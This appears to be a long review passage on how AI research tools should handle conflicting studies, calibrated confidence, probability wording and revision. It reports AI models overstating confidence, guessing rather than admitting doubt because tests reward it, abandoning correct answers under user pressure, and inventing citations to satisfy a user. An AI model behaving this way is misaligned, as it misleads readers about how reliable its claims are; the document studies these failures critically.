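An evidence table has a row for each claim and separate columns for supporting and contrary findings. In the row for C2, the supporting column would list S1 and "S3, which repeats S1", and the contrary column would list "S2, no change in grades". If the tool has no contrary findings to list for a claim, it should state in that cell whether it looked for any, because a blank cell could mean either that none exist or that nobody searched.

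The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) compares several possible answers at once. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed it to stop intelligence analysts from favouring evidence for the answer they already preferred. The analyst lists hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, then rates each pair from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as most likely. One plausible set of ratings for the school question is:

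| Evidence | Grades rise in most schools | Grades rise only in some schools | Grades do not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: trial, better grades | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| S2: larger study, no change | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| S3: review that repeats S1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| S4: news article on one school | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The matrix clearly shows the conflict between S1 and S2, but its totals are misleading. "Grades do not rise" comes last only because the matrix counts S1's result twice, the second time through S3. Without S3, it ties with "most schools" at −2. "Only in some schools" comes first because it is vague enough to fit both results, although neither study tested which schools benefit.

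Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object to ignoring positive ratings. If only negative ratings counted, a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 would rank below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, despite having much more support.

### Experiments on the method

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also ran a randomised trial with 50 UK intelligence analysts. One group learned and used ACH, while the control group chose its own methods. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 other clues. The control group was slightly more accurate, and its probabilities were more consistent with one another. The ACH group was better at judging which clues were useful. Statistical corrections helped more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and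 then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61%.

The trial does not show that tables are useless. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found from the analysts' written work that 80% of the control group had arranged the information in a similar matrix without being asked. Most of the ACH group did not keep to the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence.

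Two larger experiments found no benefit from the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) either. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 university graduates six invented graffiti cases, with informants of varying reliability. ACH did not make their judgements more coherent (for example, more alike for equivalent cases), and the experiment did not measure accuracy. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues), 191 law students considered a criminal case. Those who learned ACH rated the suspect's guilt much as the others did, but only about a third of them used the ACH matrix.

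The evidence in favour of ACH is weak. According to Mandel and colleagues, a 2008 experiment with only 24 participants found that ACH reduced bias towards a preferred answer among non-analysts, but not among analysts. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. Counting S3 separately from S1 is the same mistake, so a tool should merge such rows before anyone rates them.

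In these experiments, people filled in the matrix themselves, whereas a research tool would fill it in for readers to inspect. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool closer to this arrangement. It extracts claims, evidence and objections from documents and labels which items support or attack each claim. Users can override the labels, and the model's suggested changes to the argument take effect only when a person accepts them. Four professionals who tried it distinguished an item's role in the argument from its credibility, authority and age. The study did not test whether their conclusions became more accurate. For now, there is a reasonable case for displaying the matrix, but not for relying on its totals.

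### False balance

Listing every disagreement can create false balance, where a weak study appears to cancel out a strong one. Some measures reward this. DeepTRACE counts an answer as two-sided if it contains just one opposing statement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all documents equally.

Many disagreements also have no two sides worth listing. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses 458 queries that experts had sorted by type of conflict. Only 115 involved conflicting opinions or research findings. In another 115, different answers could all be correct, and in 62 some sources were out of date. When a source is outdated, the tool should give the current answer and perhaps mention that it changed. Because the queries come from existing test sets, these numbers do not show how common each type is in ordinary use.

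For real conflicts between studies, designers can weight the evidence by quality and independence. Suppose S1 had 200 pupils and found grades 0.20 standard deviations higher, while S2 had 800 pupils and found no difference. If the studies were otherwise similar, a meta-analysis would weight them roughly by size:

(200 × 0.20 + 800 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.04

Counting S3 as another study of 200 pupils would raise the estimate to about 0.067, so it is important to check whether S3 is independent. The report could then say that one trial found better grades, a larger study found no change and the combined estimate is close to zero, which gives the reader a conclusion without hiding the conflict between the studies.

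Zhao and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for using independent sources, acknowledging conflicts, and weighing authority and recency. The share of answers that used independent sources and missed no conflicts rose from 19% to 40%, as judged by a separate model.

Studies are harder to weigh when one is better by one standard of quality and worse by another. S1 is a trial, and if S2 only compared schools that had chosen their own start times, many reviewers would trust S1 more despite its smaller size. A model's weighting can also differ from that of experts. In 42% of its failures on conflicting studies in the biomedical test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a conclusion that one of the studies supported but the reviewers had not preferred.

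It is also difficult to establish that sources are independent. Two papers may use the same data without making this clear, and two separate studies may share a flaw, such as relying on teachers' marks. Sources that seem authoritative can also mislead a model. When Liu and colleagues gave a model feedback about conflicts, it changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore to a wrong one because several such sources described chewing it as illegal. In a preliminary test, having a model first rate the sources' trustworthiness raised overall accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

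Study quality cannot settle disagreements about values. Whether schools *should* start later depends partly on how people weigh pupils' sleep against bus costs and parents' working hours. On that question, a tool should set out the competing priorities and not treat the side with more sources as right.

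## Uncertainty: what it is about, how it is estimated and how readers take it

When studies conflict, a research tool also has to show readers how sure they should be of its conclusion. Suppose the school report showed "80% confident" next to C2, the claim that grades rise. The number could describe the evidence, one of the sources, the step from source to claim, or the tool's reliability. A reader who guesses wrong about which one it describes will misjudge what to check.

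### What a confidence statement can be about

| Subject of the statement | In the school example | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | One trial found better grades and a larger study found no change | More studies |
| Quality of a source | S4 is a news article | A source that reports its methods |
| Inference from source to claim | S4 may describe its school accurately, but C3 covers all schools | Studies of other schools, or a narrower claim |
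| The model's chance of being wrong | The tool may have misread S2 | Checking the tool's work |

A tool's confidence that it has read the studies correctly can differ greatly from its confidence in the claim they test. For example, it may be 99% sure that it has read the studies correctly and that they disagree. It would then be right to label "Studies disagree about grades" as "99% confident", but badly wrong to give "Grades rise" the same label.

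A single number also doesn't show readers which doubt is most worth pursuing. Suppose the tool is 95% likely to have read S1 correctly. If it has, S1's result is 80% likely to be right for the pupils in the study, and if it is right for them, it is 70% likely to hold at the reader's school. The chance that all three steps hold is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%. Being certain that the tool read S1 correctly would raise this only to 56%, while being certain that the result carries over to the reader's school would raise it to 76%.

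Sources that depend on each other can also inflate confidence. Suppose C2 starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a result like S1's is three times as likely if C2 is true as if it is false. S1 then raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. If the tool treats S3 as a second study of the same strength, the odds become 9:1, or 90%. But S3's finding on grades comes from S1, so S3 would report better grades even if S1 were wrong, and the odds should stay at 3:1.

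The mistake matters even more once S2 is included. If S2 is equally strong evidence in the other direction, the correct probability falls back to 50%, but the tool that counted S1 twice still arrives at 75%. S3 would not add another result, but it could add information about S1's quality or the state of the research if its authors had checked S1's methods or had searched for other trials and found none.

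### Calibration and how to measure it

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims it labels 80%, about 80% should be true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, define it by sorting statements into bins of similar confidence:

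ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracy of bin *b* − average confidence of bin *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of statements in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose tool A makes ten claims. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four of those are true. It gives the other five 60%, and two of those are true. Its ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Tool B makes the same ten claims but gives each one 60%. Six of the ten are true, so B's ECE is zero.

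| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which claim to check. This shows up in the AUC, the chance that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one. A also has a slightly better Brier score, because that score depends partly on how well the ratings separate true claims from false ones.

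Real systems show the same divergence. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) scored individual claims in GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions and got an almost perfect ECE of 0.006, but an AUC of only 0.623. A simple baseline that scored whole answers had a worse ECE (0.090) but a better AUC (0.765) and Brier score.

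Developers often correct a model's calibration after training. They compare its confidence with its accuracy on questions that have known answers, then adjust later scores, so that "90%" might become "70%". Methods that only rescale the scores leave the claims in the same order, so a reader with time to check three claims would pick the same three. The adjustment also depends on new questions resembling the ones used to make it.

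### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a numerical estimate of a model's confidence is to ask the model for one, but its answer is usually too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

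*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The scores were still useful for ranking, but they had to be recalibrated before they could be used as probabilities. Averaging several self-ratings helps somewhat, and worked better than using one in most settings tested in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompts alone do not reliably remove overconfidence, though adding repeated samples can help.

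Searching the web may make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence with and without tools on questions it got wrong both ways. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% after training with search. On a set of mathematics problems, being able to run code lowered its average confidence from 97% to 89%. Xuan and colleagues think noisy search results make the model unduly certain, whereas a program that fails is a clear sign of a mistake.

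That experiment used one model with three billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial research tools. Search also made the model more accurate, so its greater confidence was partly justified on other questions. The effect probably also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, search helped with economics and sport but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology.

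Self-ratings are least reliable on common misconceptions. When Abbasli and colleagues used questions built around them, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their claim scores for GPT-4o rose to 0.412. The model was confident in its wrong answers, and the scores repeated its mistakes because they relied on its own judgement. A method in which one model cross-examines another had an ECE of 0.112 on the same questions.

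### Agreement and entailment

Another approach is to run the same question several times and count how often a claim recurs. If C2 appears in nine of ten drafts, it scores 0.9. The idea is that invented details tend to vary more between runs than details the model has learned.

Exact repetition is too strict, since drafts word things differently, so many methods use entailment. A language model estimates the probability that one text implies another. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, average these probabilities over *m* extra drafts:

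score of claim *s* = (1/*m*) × Σ P(draft *j* implies *s*)

If five drafts imply C2 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, its score is the average of those probabilities, 0.58. This simple method did better than, or about as well as, more complicated ones, and the model's own stated confidence did worse. Using more than five extra drafts helped little more.

One of the competing methods turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It did worse, and an example from Bouchard and colleagues shows why. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model's answers can differ without any being wrong.

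Agreement between repeated runs cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Repeated runs of a research tool may also find the same web pages. Ten drafts that all rely on S3 would agree about grades without providing any more evidence than one.

A tool can also score how strongly a cited source entails a claim, as the Auditable Autonomous Research standard does with its strength *v*. The score measures only the inference from source to claim. If S4 states that later starts raise grades everywhere, its score for C3 will be close to 1, even though S4 is a news article and therefore poor evidence for such a claim.

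Scores based on sources count the sources behind a claim and weight them by reputation. But popular errors also have many sources, and several pages may repeat a single study. The automatic score behind Provenance Density, an indicator tested with readers, has both problems.

### Claims inside long reports

A report may warrant 80% confidence overall because four of its five claims are certain and one is false. Readers therefore need a score for each claim, and several studies in 2026 tested whether models can provide these scores.

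Calibration is hard to test on cited reports because nobody has a list of which claims are true. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, describe a deep research agent that attaches confidence scores to its claims. They measured its calibration on separate search questions, where its normalised expected calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The improvement is small and the error is still large, and the result does not show how well the scores work inside a report.

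The agent's confidence score is also ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues explain that it reflects how sufficiently and consistently the evidence gathered so far supports a conclusion, not the probability that the final answer is correct. Yet calibration compares the score with correctness. When the evidence strongly supports a misconception, a high score could accurately reflect that evidence and still look badly calibrated.

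To have known answers to check against, Amit and colleagues used long tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying matrices or predicting what a program returns. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For many of them, the AUC within a single long answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence barely separated correct items from incorrect ones. Scores calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its words separated them better than the confidence the model stated.

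Amit and colleagues found that models trained to reason made fewer mistakes than otherwise identical models, but their confidence was less useful for finding the mistakes that remained. Accuracy was 78% higher in relative terms, while AUC was 23% lower. Reasoning may have already removed the errors that were easiest to spot, though the researchers did not establish the cause.

They also found that errors cluster. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether the errors themselves were responsible, they corrupted earlier items in a DNA task where each item can be worked out separately. This made the next item less likely to be correct. Reports may behave differently, since a paragraph about schools is very unlike a row of numbers, but if they behave similarly, a reader who finds one false claim should become more suspicious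 of those that follow.

Bouchard and colleagues used more natural texts, namely biographies and short accounts of scientific and geographical subjects, written without a web search. The best method for each model and dataset had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80, but most methods rarely got ECE below 0.1. The scores were therefore more useful for ranking claims than as percentages to show readers. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest scores raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on biographies from 72% to about 90%, but it also shortened the text and removed some true claims.

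Studies differ on the best unit to score. Bouchard and colleagues got better results with individual claims than with sentences, while Amit and colleagues got better results with whole matrix rows than with single items. This may be because a sentence often mixes true and false claims, whereas a matrix row gives a model more text to judge without mixing subjects. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of sentence scores by about 40%, but sentences remained harder to calibrate than whole reports.

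### Why models seldom admit doubt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models discourages the answer "I don't know", even when a model is uncertain. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

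Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both know the answers to 70 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. If one model says it doesn't know those 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70 and the second scores about 76. The model that guesses ranks higher despite giving about 24 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

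*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The honest model still gets 70, while the guesser falls to 76 − 3 × 24 = 4.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that includes a made-up claim. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search fails.

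The mathematics establishes which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much the tests influence training. The argument probably applies to research reports too. Yuan and colleagues note that evaluators typically grade reports on coverage, depth, following instructions and readability. An evaluator may well treat a sentence such as "No study of primary schools was found" as a gap in coverage, even when it is the most useful thing the tool could have written.

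Training can reward accurate confidence instead. Xuan and colleagues tested a reward that subtracts the squared error in the model's confidence, as in the Brier score. In its basic form, this reward is the same for wrong and correct answers given with zero confidence, so a model may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Their revised reward always scores a correct answer above a wrong one, however unsure the model is. Across their experiments, training of this kind cut ECE by up to 68% while keeping accuracy competitive.

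### Words for probability

Organisations that report uncertain findings have long used fixed vocabularies. ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence analysts, assigns probabilities to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence in the evidence. GRADE, common in medical reviews, rates the certainty of a body of evidence.

| Scale | What it rates | Levels |
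|---|---|---|
| ICD 203, likelihood | The chance of an event or development | Seven, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%) |
| IPCC, likelihood | The chance of an outcome | From "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%) |
| IPCC, confidence | The amount and quality of evidence, and how far it agrees | Five, from "very low" to "very high" |
| GRADE | Certainty in the evidence about an effect | "High", "moderate", "low" and "very low" |

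The same probability term can mean different things in different standards. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%, while the IPCC defines them as 66–100% and 90–100%. A research tool that copies "likely" from a climate report into a security briefing therefore changes the meaning of the claim.

GRADE rates the evidence instead of giving a probability. Reviewers normally start randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low", then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or conflict between studies. If S1 is a randomised trial, the evidence for C2 might start at "high" and drop to "low" because S1 is small and S2 disagrees with it. The "low" rating would mean that further research could easily change the estimate, not that a rise in grades is improbable.

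ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. Research tools could follow the same rule. A tool could write "Grades may rise in some schools. The evidence is weak because one small trial and a larger study disagree", which is clearer than "It is likely, with low confidence, that grades rise".

People read probability words very differently when they have no agreed scale. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

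A published scale helps only if readers use it. In a 24-country study reported by David Budescu and colleagues in 2014, people tended to read the IPCC's likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) also cites research that found large differences in what people consider "very confident". The safest format is therefore probably a word with its range, such as "likely (55–80%)", provided the tool has a sound basis for the range.

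### Hedged answers

Chatbots can also express doubt in ordinary language. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. They seemed to do better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

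The benefit depends on where the hedges appear. As described earlier, Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" lowers readers' confidence even when the model has no particular reason for doubt. Misplaced hedges can make people reject correct output, as happened in a trial of word-level highlighting (see the section on whether readers check).

Models do not yet hedge very reliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research showing that they tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. They were also less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A worried patient might therefore get less information about uncertainty than a calm one asking about the same risk.

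*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* found that converting hedges such as "possibly" into numbers performed relatively poorly compared with asking the model for a number directly. To keep its language consistent, a tool should probably estimate the uncertainty first and then use fixed rules to choose the wording.

### What people think "confidence" means

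Warren and colleagues used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study how ordinary users interpret confidence indicators. They interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence.

All eight participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the same interview.

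These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85%" as the chance that the answer is right may check an important claim, while someone who takes it as proof that the answer has already been checked will not. Someone who takes it as the share of the answer that is accurate should expect to find an error somewhere. Participants also wanted to know what the number was based on, and one suggested marking the parts of an answer that needed checking.

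The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Almost 95% verified answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. Those who verified answers mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods, but 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. People seem to want to see warnings about uncertainty without having to ask for them.

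In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either correct or incorrect. Some participants saw no indicator. The others saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with matching language such as "Plant experts agree".

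Showing a word that indicated high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of answers from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correctness had about the same effect across the whole experiment, raising perceived accuracy from 3.63 for incorrect answers to 3.78 for correct ones.

The types of indicator also differed little from one another, and many did not differ reliably from having no indicator. Percentages got the lowest initial trust, even though most interviewees had preferred them for being exact. A percentage may prompt useful caution, so low trust is not necessarily a failure. The indicators also appeared less effective for the medical question, where survey respondents most wanted them.

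Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct. The differences in trust between indicators disappeared, while the effect of correctness became very large. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after an incorrect one. Wrong answers labelled as highly confident caused especially large drops, so a tool that overstates its confidence may lose more of users' trust once they discover a mistake.

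The disappearance weakens the case for indicators less than it first seems, because an indicator, like a weather forecast, is useful only before the outcome is known. The more important limitation is that the experiment showed high and low confidence with both correct and incorrect answers, so the indicator contained no information about which answers were correct. The experiment therefore measured how far a label can sway people, not how much an accurate label can help them. Participants also saw only one static example and had no decision to make.

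A tool can reduce the confusion by saying what its confidence refers to. For example, "Of past claims with this rating, 85% were correct" describes a track record, while "Two studies, conflicting results" describes the evidence. A fuller explanation of the doubt may also help, but it needs testing. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

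### Provenance Density

Zhang and colleagues found in their research on the "Fluency Trap" that an accurate indicator can make a large difference. Their indicator, Provenance Density, is a panel beside the text that shows how many of the text's claims have been verified and which sources were used. A typical panel reads "Claims 5/5" and lists three publications.

In the experiment, 81 people each rated three short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were false but equally well written, such as one about an invented Chinese dynasty. Each person saw one summary with no indicator, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with the panel.

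| Display | Average rating, false text | Average rating, true text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance Density | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The panel lowered belief in false text and raised belief in true text. The difference of 4.15 points is very large, at 1.82 standard deviations. However, only the matcha summary appeared in a false version with the panel, so its wording may have affected the result.

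More importantly, the researchers set the panel by hand, always giving true summaries a high score and false ones none. The experiment therefore tested how readers respond to an indicator that is never wrong.

Zhang and colleagues separately tested an automatic score that could drive such a panel. For each claim, the program searches the web and weights every source by its reputation and by how well its wording matches the claim. Government sites, Wikipedia and major news organisations get a reputation of 1, most other sites 0.5 and forums 0.1. The program cubes the share of matching keywords, so a source that matches half of them counts for only an eighth. The full score is

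*D* = consistency × tanh[(1/5) × Σ (total weight of the claim's sources)^1.2]

where the sum runs over all the claims in the text. Consistency is the share of pairs among five repeated answers that do not contradict each other, and tanh keeps the result below 1.

They applied it to 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 150 to questions about common misconceptions and 50 to questions about recent events. Another model judged 41 of the answers to be hallucinations. The table shows how well each part of the score separated these answers from the rest.

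| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Evidence density alone | 0.47 |
| Full score | 0.535 |
| Consistency check alone | 0.60 |

Evidence density was no better than guessing at detecting errors. The consistency check did a little better, and adding evidence density to it made the result worse. The check alone scored 0.92 on recent events, but that part of the test contained only three hallucinations.

Zhang and colleagues explain that many web pages can support a popular misconception. Judging from the formula, a page that contradicts a claim could also count as support, because it can contain all the keywords, which are capitalised words such as names. The program treats different websites as independent, so it would count S1 and S3 as two separate sources.

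The formula also adds up evidence without dividing by the number of claims. If the answers are perfectly consistent, five claims with one ideal source each give a score of tanh(1), or 0.76. Adding five invented claims with no sources leaves the score at 0.76, although half the claims are now false. Answers about established facts scored higher on average than answers about recent events (0.79 against 0.64). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the score tracks how settled a subject is, but the answers about established facts were also nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

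A rough calculation shows what this would mean for readers. Suppose the panel has only two settings, high and low, and readers respond to them as they did in the experiment, whether or not the setting is right. The expected gap between their ratings of true and false text is then

gap = 4.15 × (2 × AUC − 1)

A perfect indicator gives the full gap of 4.15 points. An AUC of 0.60, like that of the consistency check, gives a gap of 0.83 points, and an AUC of 0.5 gives none. Even the best claim-level result in Bouchard and colleagues' study, an AUC of 0.80, would give about 2.5 points.

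An indicator based on a poor measurement can also do harm, especially if the display is convincing. If it showed "high" for 80% of both true and false texts, the average rating of false texts would be 0.8 × 8.08 + 0.2 × 3.93 = 7.25, a point higher than with no indicator.

Before showing a percentage, developers should test it on claims like those in the tool's reports and publish the result. Without such a test, the tool can report simpler facts that a reader can confirm, such as how many independent studies it found and whether they agree.

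## Revision: how a conclusion should change and what record it should leave

A research tool should change its conclusions when the evidence changes. Suppose the tool found S2, the larger study with no change in grades, only after delivering the school report. Replacing "Grades rise" with a weaker claim would then be a revision. A revision is a change to a conclusion or its confidence, made for a stated reason, with the earlier version kept.

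Other kinds of change can look the same to someone who sees only the new text. In a correction, the tool repairs its own mistake. If it had S2 from the start but misread it, the evidence has not changed, and the record should mention the misreading because the tool may have misread other studies too. In a regeneration, the tool runs the whole task again. The new report may say "grades may rise" because the tool found S2, or only because the model generated different wording. A tool can also change its conclusion because a user writes "I don't think that's right" without offering any evidence.

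### Giving way to a user

Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its users sycophancy. They often measure it with a flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a user objects. A flip rate treats a model that finds its own mistake the same as one that abandons a correct answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore use two rates:

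- Unsupported yielding is the share of correct answers that a model gives up when a user disagrees without evidence.
- Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when it receives relevant evidence.

In tests of four small open models, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure from the user and updated 60.7% of its wrong ones. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%. The user proposed a specific wrong answer, which is stronger pressure than simple doubt. Training Llama to resist pressure reduced yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points but also reduced updating by about 50 points. On another dataset, the same training improved both rates, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. All four models also updated less often when the same evidence was presented as the user's own opinion.

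Doubt without evidence can sometimes help. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could reply with at most 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6% of its right answers. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the correction rate and *k* the rate of giving up right answers, the challenge changes accuracy by

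(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy, so the change was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 points. If the same rates applied to a tool that was right 95% of the time, its accuracy would fall by about 11 points, because it would have far more right answers to lose than errors to fix. But a more accurate model may well change its answers less often.

Multiple-choice questions also make self-correction easier, since only three other options remain. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) used questions with short free answers and found that models almost never corrected an error when the user disagreed or asked again. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after a user asked it to answer again. Supplying the correct answer repaired 75–95% of them, depending on the wording. But the models also often adopted wrong answers that the user supplied. A retrieved sentence repaired 67–76%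 of persistent errors when it contained the answer, but at most 12% by the main scoring method when it didn't.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how often eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, changed their answers when a user objected. It replayed each conversation without the objection and subtracted the changes that happened anyway. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no change in either case. A model that keeps its answer under one kind of objection may therefore change it under another.

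Six of the models also did arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, mainly because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

The effect of an objection on models' answers was also almost 40 points larger for moral questions they answered differently between runs than for those they always answered the same way. Contested conclusions such as C2 may well belong to the first group, so a research tool may be most likely to yield to objections where its readers most need an independent judgement.

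These experiments used single questions. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes rules for writing scientific papers with AI and tests a short version on a task closer to report writing, in which models drafted literature reviews from a fixed set of papers. Some of the required topics had no support in those papers, and the rules told the models to mark such gaps with placeholders. The user then insisted that the editor would accept only real citations. GPT-4o mini filled 72% of the gaps with citations that were invented or came from outside the permitted set. GPT-5.2 did so for 8% and generally asked the user to supply a suitable paper instead. The test covered only 60 gaps, but GPT-5.2's response is a good example for a research tool to follow. When a user objects, the tool can check the claim again and change it only if it can name new evidence or a specific mistake.

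### Recording what each claim depends on

To revise a report, a tool has to identify which claims a piece of evidence affects. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a system that addresses this problem, called a truth maintenance system, which records the reasons for another program's beliefs. It stores each belief with one or more justifications. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid and "out" if none is. "Out" means that the program has no current reason to accept the belief, not that the belief is false.

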